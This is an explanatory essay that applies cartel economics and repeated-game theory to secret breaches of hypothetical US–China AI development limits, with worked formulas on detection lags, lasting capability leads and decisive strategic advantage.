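# Secret breaches of AI limits: when the gains from cheating accumulate and cannot be undone

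## Why secret AI training differs from a secret price cut

A restraint agreement on artificial intelligence is a deal in which each of two rival states limits its AI development on condition that the other does the same. Researchers have drafted several such agreements for the United States and China. An obvious doubt about all of them is that one state might secretly go on building more powerful systems while the other kept its word. Economists have long studied a similar problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high even though each could make money by quietly selling for less. They have worked out how quickly rivals must notice cheating for the fear of losing future cooperation to keep everyone honest. The standard theory assumes that a cheater's gain ends when the cheating ends, but a secret AI programme may produce a gain that lasts after the programme stops.

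### Two cheaters on the day of discovery

Suppose the only two cement makers in a region agree to charge $100 a tonne. One of them secretly offers some customers $92 and earns an extra $2 million a month from the new orders. After six months the other firm finds out and cuts its own price, and the new orders stop. The cheater still has the $12 million, but the money doesn't help it keep the customers it won, and a long price war can easily cost it more than that.

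Now suppose that two states agree to train no AI system above a certain size, and one of them trains larger systems in a concealed data centre. After a year the other state finds out, leaves the agreement and resumes its own work at full speed. By then the violator has a finished system that its rival lacks, staff who know how to build the next one, and whatever the system has already produced. Suppose the rival is eight months of work behind and, with both sides now racing, closes one month of the gap every quarter. The violator then stays ahead for two more years, even though the rival has carried out its threat to stop restraining itself.

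The cement maker's extra profit is a flow gain, which arrives only while the cheating lasts. The state's advantage is a stock gain, which builds up during the cheating and remains after it stops. The cement maker also keeps the profit it has already made, but that is a fixed sum, and punishment can outweigh it. The state's capability lead, measured in the months of work the other state would need to catch up, continues to bring benefits after the cheating is discovered. The lead may also weaken the punishment, because a state with better AI could be harder to outcompete or threaten.

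The two kinds of cheating also come to light differently. A secret price cut earns nothing until it reaches customers, so they know about it, and the rival can see its own orders fall. Training produces its gain inside the violator's own facilities, and the rival loses nothing it can measure until the violator uses the new system. A covert programme, meaning AI development beyond the agreed limits that one party hides from the other, may instead be detected through its inputs. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a large training run as a fairly visible industrial event, since it takes chips, electrical power and coordination and can leave evidence before the model is complete.

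### What a covert programme makes, and what an agreement would limit

A present-day AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to a user's input. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights in such models at hundreds of billions to trillions. Training is the automated process that adjusts the weights, through an enormous amount of arithmetic, until the model performs well. Once training ends, anyone who has the file of weights and enough suitable chips can run the model.

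Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, multiples of the capacity of one widely used Nvidia chip. AI progress comes from more compute and from better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same amount of computation.

A treaty can limit the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP (single floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication). A draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings, a quantity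 that cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about two years of continuous work to reach 10^24. A violator who wanted to finish quickly would need a much larger hidden cluster. Because algorithms matter too, the draft also restricts some research.

Daley considers a weaker agreement, under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set size in advance and submit it to monitoring. This agreement lets development continue, but a country that trains in secret still breaches it and gets the same kind of gain as it would from breaching a stricter limit.

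Scher and colleagues expect that a US–China deal without enforcement elsewhere would hold only until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. Daley describes his two-party case as a simplification that isolates the bargain between the two. The simplification is useful for studying cheating because each party knows whose breach it has to fear, and there is no question of who should bear the burden of punishing a breach.

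### Retaliation as the only enforcement

Courts can enforce ordinary contracts, but most countries outlaw cartels and their courts will not enforce cartel agreements. Treaties have a similar problem, because no authority can compel the strongest states to comply. Cartels and treaties therefore both rely on retaliation, the injured party's own ability to make the cheater worse off. Although cartels and AI treaties differ in other ways, this shared weakness makes cartel theory a useful starting point for thinking about AI treaties.

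The simplest retaliation is to quit the agreement. Scher and colleagues add sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, action to disrupt the violator's AI development. Daley suggests graduated responses, including closer inspection and the suspension of market access. Apart from physical disruption, these measures take away future benefits but leave the violator with what it gained from months of hidden work. They deter a state only if it expects to value future cooperation more than those gains.

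Some promises between the US and Chinese governments don't even include a way to detect a breach. On 20 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. No written statement from their talks contains the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither government has grounds to retaliate until somebody can show that the other broke the agreement.

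### What a response can undo

Chips are the part of an AI lead that a response to cheating can most clearly target. Because they are physical objects, inspectors can count and remove them, and a government can cut off their power or supply. The United States already restricts supply. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But removing chips from a violator's own territory requires its consent or force, and a state that loses access to foreign chips can try to make its own, as Trump conceded about China on 20 November.

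A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The violator can copy the file in hours and keep the copies anywhere. Even if it deletes one in front of inspectors, it cannot prove that no others exist. This is the point of Daley's remark that a monitoring system which catches a run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". Removing chips still helps, because the weights are useless without hardware to run them. But running a finished model generally takes far fewer chips than training it did, so a violator that lost its large cluster could keep using the model. Some models also gain abilities, without a new training run, when they spend more compute working through a problem.

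Methods are harder still to take back. Engineers who spend a year of secret training finding out which recipes work cannot unlearn them, so a state could confess, hand over every chip, return to full compliance and still keep its advantage. Daley treats this as a separate problem from hiding a data centre, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute and may let a lawful run produce the result that the limit existed to prevent.

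The violator also keeps whatever it gained from using the system before discovery, including any weaknesses the model found in the rival's computer networks and any help it gave in designing its own successor.

The injured state could instead demand a copy of the weights and an account of the methods. That would shrink the cheater's lead by helping the injured state catch up, but it would leave both states with systems they had agreed not to build.

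A lead can still shrink as rivals copy, steal, hire and rediscover, and it shrinks faster when these are easier to do. Scher and colleagues guessed in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That guess assumes a fairly open race, in which developers sell their products and publish some of their research. A covert programme would publish nothing, so its lead might last longer. If a lead vanished within weeks of discovery, a stock gain would be much like the cement maker's profit, and ordinary cartel reasoning would nearly suffice. If the lead were large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, known as a decisive strategic advantage, no later punishment could match it.

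Much of the disagreement over whether AI treaties can work is about which of these cases is closer to the truth. Daley thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead would become durable. If a lead does last, he expects the leading state to have no incentive to take part. Current policy gives some reason for worry. In November, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. This suggests that at least one of the two governments already sees a lead as worth holding for its own sake.

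### Where matters stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a binding limit on AI development, but the two governments have begun talks. The two leaders agreed to the talks in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and the first session took place in September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. On 25 September the White House announced a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred term for AI), with the next exchange due by November and a channel for reporting incidents; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching language from Beijing. Bessent said the agenda covered testing methods, human control and alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China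 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety risks, but the official account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither a cap on development nor a session of the dialogue. Trump said the next day that the two would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* advises expecting regular contact between technical experts, not a trade of concessions. Detailed designs for a binding limit exist only as proposals, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft and the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario in which the two governments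 delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Six questions for an assessor

If the two governments ever signed such a limit, anyone judging whether it would hold would need to answer six questions, roughly in this order.

1. What does cheating gain? An assessor has to separate the flow from the stock and put a value on each. The value depends on the state's discount rate, which is how much less it values a benefit for each year it must wait. In a cartel, patience favours honesty. With a stock gain it cuts both ways, because a patient state cares more about the cooperation it would lose and also more about a lead that lasts.

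2. How fast does the gain grow? The quantity to estimate is the breakout time, from the start of secret work to a lead that a response can no longer undo. It depends on how many chips the state can hide and how good its methods are.

3. How long would the lead last? This is the matter of lead decay, the rate at which a lead shrinks as the other side copies, learns or catches up.

4. How soon would the other side know? The detection lag runs from the start of the breach to a finding convincing enough to act on. A satellite photograph of an unexplained building does not end it if the government holding the photograph cannot persuade itself, or its allies, of what the building is for.

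5. How soon would an answer take effect? The response delay runs from that finding until the response works. Subtracting it from the breakout time gives the response window, the latest a finding can come and still be useful. With a breakout time of twelve months and a response delay of four, the window is eight months, and a finding in the ninth month comes too late however certain it is.

6. What follows discovery? The injured state might renegotiate, punish, or race to catch up. It might also consider preventive war, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. A lead that survives discovery makes that expectation more reasonable, so the feature that makes secret training tempting to one side may also make its exposure dangerous to both.

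## Setting the baseline: how much delay a cartel can tolerate

A cartel member tempted to cheat weighs extra profit now against lost cooperation later. Economists can express this choice in one line of algebra, which gives the longest detection delay at which cooperating is still at least as profitable as cheating. For patient parties, that delay can be more than a decade.

### The condition for two rivals

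Suppose two rivals have agreed to hold back, with no end date. While both comply, each earns C a year. A side that cheats earns more, D a year, until the other side finds out. Both then stop holding back for good, and each earns P a year, which is less than C. Economists call cooperating until the other side cheats, and never again after that, a trigger strategy. The threat is believable because a side that kept holding back alone would earn even less than P.

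A side with discount rate r values a benefit that arrives in t years at e^(−rt) of what it would be worth today, where e is about 2.718. On that reckoning C a year for ever is worth C/r now. Cheating brings D a year until the detection lag L has passed and P a year from then on. The first stretch is worth D(1 − e^(−rL))/r and the second is worth Pe^(−rL)/r. The factor 1/r appears throughout and drops out, so honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

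C ≥ D(1 − e^(−rL)) + Pe^(−rL).

Collecting the terms in e^(−rL) gives

e^(−rL) ≥ (D − C)/(D − P),

and taking logarithms gives the longest lag the agreement can tolerate:

L = (1/r) ln[(D − P)/(D − C)].

If C = 3, D = 5 and P = 1, in units of benefit per year, then at a discount rate of 5% honesty is worth 3/0.05, or 60. Hidden cheating followed by collapse is worth about 51 if the cheating lasts ten years and about 71 if it lasts twenty. It is worth the same as honesty if it stays hidden for about 14 years, or about 7 years at a discount rate of 10%.

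With these numbers the cheater gains 2 a year before discovery and loses 2 a year afterwards, so it breaks even when the years before discovery carry half of all the weight it puts on the future. A side that discounts at 5% puts half of that weight on the first 14 years, so the agreement can survive a discovery lag of up to 14 years. This maximum lag is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so halving the rate doubles it.

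The payoffs matter as well. The table gives the longest tolerable lag in years for four sets of them.

| Yearly benefit under restraint, cheating and collapse | 5% discount rate | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 1 (the example above) | 14 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 3, 9, 1 (a larger temptation) | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 3, 5, 2.5 (a collapse that hardly hurts) | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 3, 5, −1 (collapse plus sanctions) | 22 | 11 | 5.5 |

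The discount rate r has to cover both impatience and the risk that the agreement falls apart for unrelated reasons, such as a change of government. If that risk is 10% a year, it adds 10 percentage points to r. A state that would otherwise discount at 5% then behaves like one that discounts at 15%, and its tolerable lag in the first row drops from 14 years to under 5.

The formula also assumes that retaliation follows discovery at once. If it doesn't, the response delay uses up part of L. Each state has its own condition, because its temptation to cheat depends on how slowly the other would find out. A patient state with excellent intelligence services can still lose the agreement because its rival is impatient, or because it knows its rival monitors it poorly. The largest assumption is that the cheater's extra gain stops on discovery, whereas the gain from a capability lead would continue.

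When the condition holds, cooperation is possible but not certain. Under the folk theorem, the general result behind the condition, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that leaves each better off than the worst the others can impose. Mutual cheating is also stable, however patient the players are, because a side that expects the other to cheat does best by cheating too.

### News that arrives late

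The derivation assumes that news of a breach arrives exactly L years later. In practice the delay varies, and each side may not know whether the other has heard. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) examines whether cooperation survives these complications.

In their simplest case, the players act in rounds and every report arrives within a fixed number of rounds. Suppose a round lasts a year and the slowest report takes nine years. The players can then split the years into ten separate games, with years 0, 10 and 20 in the first, years 1, 11 and 21 in the second, and so on. In year 10 a player responds only to what happened in year 0, which everybody has heard about by then. Each game works like one with no lag and ten years between rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that somewhat more patient players can sustain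 with the lag whatever patient players can sustain when they see everything at once. For payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, the discount rate must be about 7% or lower, as the formula above gives for a ten-year lag. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) reaches a similar result for fixed delays that differ between pairs of players.

Fudenberg and colleagues then remove the upper limit on the lag, so some reports may never come. Two players can still cooperate if the reports that do arrive are nearly always accurate and the chance of a report never arriving is small enough. The proof also assumes that each report is dated, so a player knows which round it describes, and that the pattern of lags is fixed in advance, whatever the players do. A state that pays for better concealment breaks the assumption about lags, because it chooses to lengthen its rival's lag. It also raises the chance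 that no report ever comes, which has to stay small for the result to hold.

### Evidence that could be innocent

Evidence of cheating on a cartel often has other explanations, and in 1964 the economist George Stigler treated this as the central difficulty of collusion. A firm that loses more customers than chance would explain may suspect a rival of secret discounts, but customers also leave for ordinary reasons. Stigler considered detection much more important than punishment, because he reasoned that once rivals knew about a price cut, they would match it and the cut would stop winning business.

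In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a cartel whose evidence of cheating is never conclusive. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output. Athey and Bagwell later described this price as a noisy signal of what the firms produced. A low price may mean that someone cheated by producing too much, or that demand was weak. The firms agree that if the price falls below a set level, they will start a price war, in which they all produce at the competitive rate for a fixed time before returning to restraint. Green and Porter show that this plan can keep every firm from cheating, but that price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms know that nobody cheated, but they have to fight anyway because cheating would be profitable if they let low prices pass. The plan relies on every firm seeing the same price, so that they always agree on whether a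 war has begun, and two governments with separate intelligence services have no such common signal.

False alarms shorten the delay an agreement can tolerate and reduce its value. Suppose any alarm ends the agreement for good, and that an honest side sets one off at a rate of f a year and a cheating side at a higher rate h. With yearly payoffs of 3 for mutual honesty, 5 for cheating and 1 for no agreement, honesty is the better choice if h is at least r + 2f, where r is the discount rate. At a 5% discount rate and with no false alarms, the watchers need only a 5% chance a year of catching a cheater, an average wait of 20 years. This is longer than the earlier 14 because a chance of early discovery deters more than an equal chance of late discovery encourages. If honest conduct sets off alarms at 10% a year, the watchers need to catch a cheater at 25% a year, an average wait of 4 years. The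 agreement's value to each side also falls from 60 to about 33, compared with 20 for having no agreement. Green and Porter's price wars end after a while, which makes a mistaken one less damaging but also weakens the threat.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) showed that faster reporting can make cooperation harder to sustain when evidence is noisy. It compared three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period before players can change their actions, and a shorter wait before accumulated information is reported. When players observe each other perfectly, all three are equivalent. When the evidence is noisy, a lower interest rate still helps, but the other two changes reduce the scope for cooperation if the interest rate is already small.

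An invented inspection scheme shows why. Each month a sensor gives a reading that looks suspicious 10% of the time if a state is honest and 50% of the time if it is cheating. If one suspicious reading ends the agreement, an honest state has only a 28% chance of getting through a year. If ending it takes four suspicious readings out of twelve, an honest state triggers the rule in under 3% of years, and a state that cheats all year triggers it in about 93%. But if the readings are published monthly, a state that reaches December with two suspicious readings can cheat that month without risk, because a third would not end the agreement. Withholding all twelve readings until the end of the year removes that opportunity. Delay helps here only because the readings are still taken each month, so it would not help with a hidden data centre that no sensor covers.

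The more recent *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision to punish as a statistical test. Players keep testing whether a rival's conduct fits the agreement and retaliate permanently once the evidence is strong enough, much as anti-doping authorities follow an athlete's blood values over years. One of the paper's two tests limits the chance of ever punishing an honest player, but it works only against a cheater who cheats in the same way throughout. The other works against cheaters who vary their methods, but it lacks that overall limit. For the first test, the paper also bounds the expected time to detection, and the bound depends on how far the cheater departs from the agreement. The players see every action the rival takes and have to infer only the strategy behind it, which is easier than detecting a hidden action.

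### Cheating in the sugar trade

Cartels rarely leave good records, since their members have reason to destroy them. The Sugar Institute is an exception. Fourteen firms with nearly all of the cane sugar refining capacity in the United States formed this trade association in December 1927. Louis Placé, vice president of a mid-size refinery in Philadelphia, wrote more than 500 pages of notes on its meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. Only about six of his colleagues read them, so he could be frank. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, used the notes to study how the members dealt with cheating.

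The Institute set rules on how members could sell, rather than prices or market shares, and these rules made secret discounts easier to spot. Members had to report every sale of damaged sugar, for instance, because a refiner could otherwise give a favoured customer a discount by billing good sugar as damaged. Some rules cost money. The Institute refused to let large buyers in Buffalo take delivery by barge, even when they were willing to pay the much higher railway rate, because it feared that barge charges would hide discounts. Members had little need to retaliate faster, because they often matched an announced price cut within minutes, and customers knew to wait for the response before buying. Almost all of the delay L in the formula was therefore the time it took to detect a secret discount.

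Collusion partly worked. The margin between the price of refined sugar and its cost rose by about 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds from the previous three years. The margin as a share of the price reached about three quarters of what Genesove and Mullin regard as a realistic monopoly level.

Members cheated anyway, and the others usually let an occasional incident pass. They answered open violations, or persistent cheating on one kind of term, by cheating in the same way on the same scale, and reserved harsh punishment for massive cheating. Under a trigger strategy, any breach would have ended all cooperation. Matching a small breach with a small response is still compatible with the condition. If a small cheat gains 0.2 a year and the response costs the cheater 0.2 a year, the ratio in the formula is still 2 and the tolerable lag at 5% is still 14 years. The incidents that drew no response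 are harder to reconcile with the condition. Genesove and Mullin trace the restraint partly to the refiners' contracts with their sales agents.

The refiners also didn't look for cheating in shifts of market share, as theories following Stigler predict. They announced their plans in advance and argued over accusations at weekly meetings, where a member could explain itself before anyone retaliated. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, found that talk helped in another way in a laboratory game. Credible threats to punish cheating, made before play began, were the most effective messages for supporting collusion, and promises to cooperate also helped.

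The sugar evidence comes from one member's notes on a single cartel over about eighteen months, and Placé could record only cheating that somebody suspected. The refiners were also looking for discounts that had to pass through customers, brokers and shippers.

### Reaction speed in the laboratory

Experimenters can change the lag and hold everything else fixed. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, play in pairs for 60 seconds at a time, with a new anonymous partner each time. Each player could switch freely between cooperating and defecting. If both cooperated for the whole minute, each earned 10 points, at 5 cents a point. A lone defector earned 14 or 18 points a minute while the partner earned nothing, and two defectors earned 4 or 8 each.

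In one version, players saw each other's switches almost instantly. In a second, the minute was divided into eight steps, and players learned their partner's choice only at the end of each step. In a third, they learned it only at the end of the minute. Once players had settled down, the median share of time spent in mutual cooperation was 89% in the first version, 25% in the second and zero in the third. Further sessions divided the minute into between 2 and 60 steps. With 2 or 4 steps, cooperation never became established. It rose almost linearly as the steps got shorter, and with one-second steps it came close to the rate for instant reaction.

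Unlike in the formula's setting, the players knew when each game would end, and a minute is too short for discounting. Standard theory predicts that perfectly calculating players would defect from the start. Friedman and Oprea explain the results by supposing that players accept slightly less than the best possible payoff. With quick reactions, a player who cooperates until the partner defects can lose very little, only what the partner gains before the player reacts plus a chance to defect first. For one set of payoffs, their model predicts that each extra hundredth of the period spent waiting to react lowers cooperation by about 4 percentage points, and the data fit that prediction closely.

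Cooperation among the students varied across the four sets of payoffs as the cartel formula would predict. In the eight-step version, the median cooperation rate was 75% when the ratio (D − P)/(D − C) was 2.5, 50% when it was 1.75, and zero when it was 1.5 or 1.25.

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two AI language models play a similar one-minute game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1. Cooperation fell when the delay rose from zero to 5 or 10 seconds, but partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. The researchers think the longer delays broke up chains of retaliation between the agents, which they had instructed to be agreeable. They ran ten trials for each delay and used one personality profile, so the recovery is weak evidence about how other players would behave.

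The students, like the sugar refiners, were quick to forgive. When a player defected from mutual cooperation before the last ten seconds, the defector was the first to return to cooperation in 82% of cases, and the partner was first in another 16%. Forgiving cost them little, because in the fast version a defector usually gained less than a cent before the partner responded, and the partner could always see the defection on the screen.

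## Changing the condition when the gain accumulates

In the earlier example with a 5% discount rate, the cartel condition could hold with up to 14 years of undetected cheating, assuming that the cheater's extra gain stops on discovery. A simple illustrative model keeps the same benefits from restraint and collapse but makes the gain a lasting capability lead. The limit can then be as short as eight months, and if the lead never fades, greater patience does not lengthen it.

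### A lead that outlasts its discovery

As in the cartel case, two states each earn C a year while both hold back and P a year when both race. One of them starts a covert programme, which adds g months of lead for each month it stays hidden. The programme earns nothing extra while it is secret, because open use of the new system would reveal it. After L months, which include any delay in responding, the other state has found out and both go back to racing. Both then earn P a year, and the violator earns an extra b a year for each month of lead it still has. The lead decays at a rate λ, so a fraction e^(−λs) remains after s years. If the lead halves every year, λ is about 0.69.

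Honesty and hidden cheating both earn C a year until the day of discovery, so only the years after it can make a difference. On that day the lead is gL months and brings in bgL a year. After s more years it brings in bgLe^(−λs), and the state discounts this by a further e^(−rs). Multiplying the two factors gives e^(−(r+λ)s). A shrinking lead is therefore worth as much as a permanent one would be to a state with the higher discount rate r + λ, which is

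bgL/(r + λ).

The violator has also lost C − P a year for ever, which is worth (C − P)/r. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when the lead is worth no more than the lost cooperation:

bgL/(r + λ) ≤ (C − P)/r.

Multiplying both sides by r + λ and dividing by bg gives the longest lag the agreement can tolerate:

L ≤ (C − P)(r + λ)/(r·b·g).

Let C be 3 and P be 1, so cooperation is worth 2 a year. Let g be 1, so a month of secret work adds a month of lead, and let b be 0.25, so each month of lead brings in 0.25 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, a lead that never decays gives a limit of (2 × 0.05)/(0.05 × 0.25), or 8 months. If the lead halves every year, the limit is (2 × 0.743)/(0.05 × 0.25), or about 119 months, nearly ten years.

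These are round numbers, and the real g and λ would have to be estimated separately, but the formula shows how much each matters. A covert programme that worked at a quarter of the speed would have to stay hidden four times as long to be worthwhile. Sanctions that cost the violator an extra 1 a year, for as long as the lead lasts, would raise the limit from eight months to twelve.

The model also assumes that the lead doesn't shrink while the programme is secret, because the rival is holding back and has nothing to copy. This may overstate the violator's lead, since the rival might rediscover some of the methods through permitted research or get them through spies. If the lead halved every year during the secret period too, it could never exceed about 17 months, however long the programme ran, and cheating would never be worthwhile. With these numbers, cheating would also never be worthwhile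 for any other lead that halves in less than about 2.8 years.

### Why patience stops helping

The table gives the longest tolerable lag in months for different rates of decay and different discount rates, with the other values as before.

| Time for the lead to halve | 10% discount rate | 5% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 years | 14 | 19 | 30 |
| 5 years | 19 | 30 | 52 |
| 2 years | 36 | 63 | 119 |
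| 1 year | 63 | 119 | 230 |

Patience deters a cartel cheater because the gain comes before the loss. With a permanent lead, the gain and the loss both begin on the day of discovery and last for ever. A benefit of 1 a year for ever is worth 20 at a discount rate of 5% and 40 at 2.5%. Halving the rate therefore doubles the value of the lost cooperation, from 40 to 80, but also doubles the value of an eight-month lead, from 40 to 80. The discount rate cancels out of the formula, leaving (C − P)/(bg).

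Punishment in this model can only reduce the violator's yearly benefit to P plus whatever its lead brings in. Each month of permanent lead raises that floor by 0.25. After eight months the floor has risen from 1 to 3, which is what the state would have earned by complying, so the threat to end the agreement no longer deters it.

When the lead decays, the limit in this example is 8 × (1 + λ/r) months. Patience affects the limit only through the ratio λ/r, so it helps a lot when the lead fades quickly relative to how far ahead the state looks, and hardly at all when the lead fades slowly.

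Patience can even make matters worse. The cartel formula treats the risk that an agreement collapses for unrelated reasons as a form of impatience. But a lead survives such a collapse, so the risk lowers the value of cooperation without lowering the value of the lead. If the agreement has a 10% chance a year of collapsing this way, the limit for a permanent lead drops from 8 months to under 3 at a discount rate of 5%, and to under 2 at 2.5%. For a lead that halves every year, the limit drops from 119 months to under 40 at 5%, and no amount of patience can raise it above about 55.

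The same thing happens if the injured state forgives the breach and the two states resume their agreement after ten years, with the violator keeping its permanent lead. The limit is then about 3 months at a discount rate of 5% and less than 2 months at 2.5%, because a more patient state gives less weight to the ten bad years and more to the lead that continues after them.

### Detection at a random time

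A real violator wouldn't know when discovery would come. Suppose that watchers catch a covert programme at a constant rate of m a year, so that the chance of its staying hidden for t years is e^(−mt). On average, discounted to the start of the breach, the lead at discovery is worth bg/(r + λ) multiplied by m/(m + r)², and the lost cooperation is worth (C − P)/r multiplied by m/(m + r). Cancelling the common factor puts 1/(m + r) in the place of L:

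1/(m + r) ≤ (C − P)(r + λ)/(r·b·g).

With m and r measured per year, g becomes 12 months of lead per year of secrecy. For a permanent lead, the right-hand side is two thirds of a year, so at a discount rate of 5% the detection rate must be at least 1.45 a year. At that rate, a secret programme goes undiscovered for just over eight months on average and has a 77% chance of being discovered within the first year. For a lead that halves every year, a detection rate of 0.05 a year is enough, which is an average wait of nearly 20 years.

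If a violator can secretly use its lead while building it, the required rate for a permanent lead rises slightly, to 1.5 a year, whatever the discount rate. The same rate also deters a violator from cheating for a few weeks and then stopping, since each month of secret work adds the same gain and the same risk as the last.

### Progress that compounds

So far every month of secret work has added the same amount of lead. An AI system that helps to design its successor could make each month more productive than the one before. If the programme's speed grows at a rate of a per month, its lead after L months is (g/a)(e^(aL) − 1). The lead at which cheating breaks even is unchanged. Calling it X, the new limit is

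L ≤ (1/a) ln(1 + aX/g).

In the example, X is 8 months for a permanent lead and 119 months for a lead that halves every year. If the programme's speed doubles every six months, the tolerable lag falls to about 5.7 months in the first case and 23 months in the second. It falls much more in the second case because the speed has longer to compound.

Raising the stakes now helps much less, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of X. If cooperation were worth 4 a year, the limit for the lead that halves every year would rise from 119 months to 238 with steady progress, but only from 23 to 29 with compounding. Doubling the stake adds at most one doubling time, which is six months here, however severe the punishment already is. Halving the discount rate gives a similarly small improvement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, solves a fuller model of a pause in which growing compute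 has a similar effect on the time available for a response.

Random detection works badly when gains compound, because a few programmes escape notice for a long time by luck and build enormous leads. In the formula for random detection, 1/(m + r) becomes 1/(m + r − a), with a now measured per year. If a programme doubles its speed every year, the average wait for discovery must be about eight months, compared with nearly 20 years under steady progress. This calculation exaggerates the danger because it assumes the doubling never stops, but it shows that a good average detection time is a poor guide when the largest gains come from the programmes that watchers miss.

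### A lead that ends the contest

A lead might instead be worth little until it reaches a certain size, and then be worth a great deal. Suppose that a lead of K months gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, worth W a year for ever, and that nothing the rival does afterwards can reduce it. A government whose secret programme is sure to reach that lead undetected receives C a year until then and W a year afterwards. This is better than receiving C a year for ever whenever W is greater than C. Neither the discount rate nor P appears in the comparison, so more severe sanctions and more patient governments make no difference. The outcome then depends on whether the other side can find the programme and stop it within the K/g months it needs.

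If detection is a matter of chance, the threat of punishment regains some force. Let q be the probability that the programme reaches the threshold before anyone stops it, and suppose that a programme stopped earlier leaves nothing useful behind. To a very patient state, cheating is worth qW + (1 − q)P a year on average, and honesty is worth C. Restraint holds if

q ≤ (C − P)/(W − P).

If domination is worth 9 a year, compared with 3 for restraint and 1 for collapse, a state will refrain only if its chance of reaching the threshold undetected is at most 25%. If domination is worth 21 a year, that chance must be at most 10%. If reaching the threshold takes a year of secret work and the detection rate is constant, the average time to detection must be at most 8.7 months in the first case and 5.2 months in the second.

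After the threshold, the outcome depends on what the winner chooses to do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models of how states signal their willingness to fight. In the last move of its game, the state that has obtained a decisive strategic advantage either exploits its rival or leaves it alone. Its payoff from exploitation depends partly on a signal it sent earlier, so it can reduce its incentive to exploit before it gains the advantage. Because the rival can act only before the last move, such a model needs a reason for restraint other than retaliation, such as the leading state's character or a penalty for exploitation that it has already accepted.

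### The theorem that patience usually supports

The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in repeated games, where the choices and payoffs are the same in every round whatever happened before. A capability lead breaks this condition because cheating this year changes what each side can get next year.

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953 to deal with such links. In these games, payoffs depend on a current position that the players' actions can change, such as a stock of capital or, in secret AI training, the size of one state's lead. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the folk theorem to a wide range of these games. He found that when players are very patient, stochastic games resemble repeated games, despite offering many more ways to cheat.

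*Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) states the conditions for the extension. The long-run payoffs that the players can achieve must not depend on the starting position, and neither must the worst long-run payoff that the others can force on a player. The set of achievable payoffs must also have full dimension, which with two players means, roughly, that one player's payoff doesn't determine the other's.

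A lead that decays satisfies the requirement about starting positions. If the gap between two rivals halves every year, even a one-year lead will be tiny after ten years, and a sufficiently patient state cares mostly about what happens after that. A permanent lead violates the requirement because its holder can always count on P + bgL, so the worst that the other side can do depends on who cheated in the past. Cooperation may still be possible, since Dutta's assumptions are sufficient for it but may not be necessary. In the illustrative model, restraint still holds when cheating is discovered within eight months. But patient players lose the guarantee that enough patience will make up for slow detection.

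Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, use a related condition that is easier to check against a real rivalry. A game is irreducible if no single player can prevent the others from eventually bringing it, with some probability, to any other position. For two countries, this means the injured side could catch up again even if the violator did everything it could to stay ahead. They cite a model of competing firms that gain know-how by making sales and lose it through forgetting, so rivals can recover from any firm's advantage. They note that when some move is irreversible, a single act of cheating can permanently change what the players can achieve.

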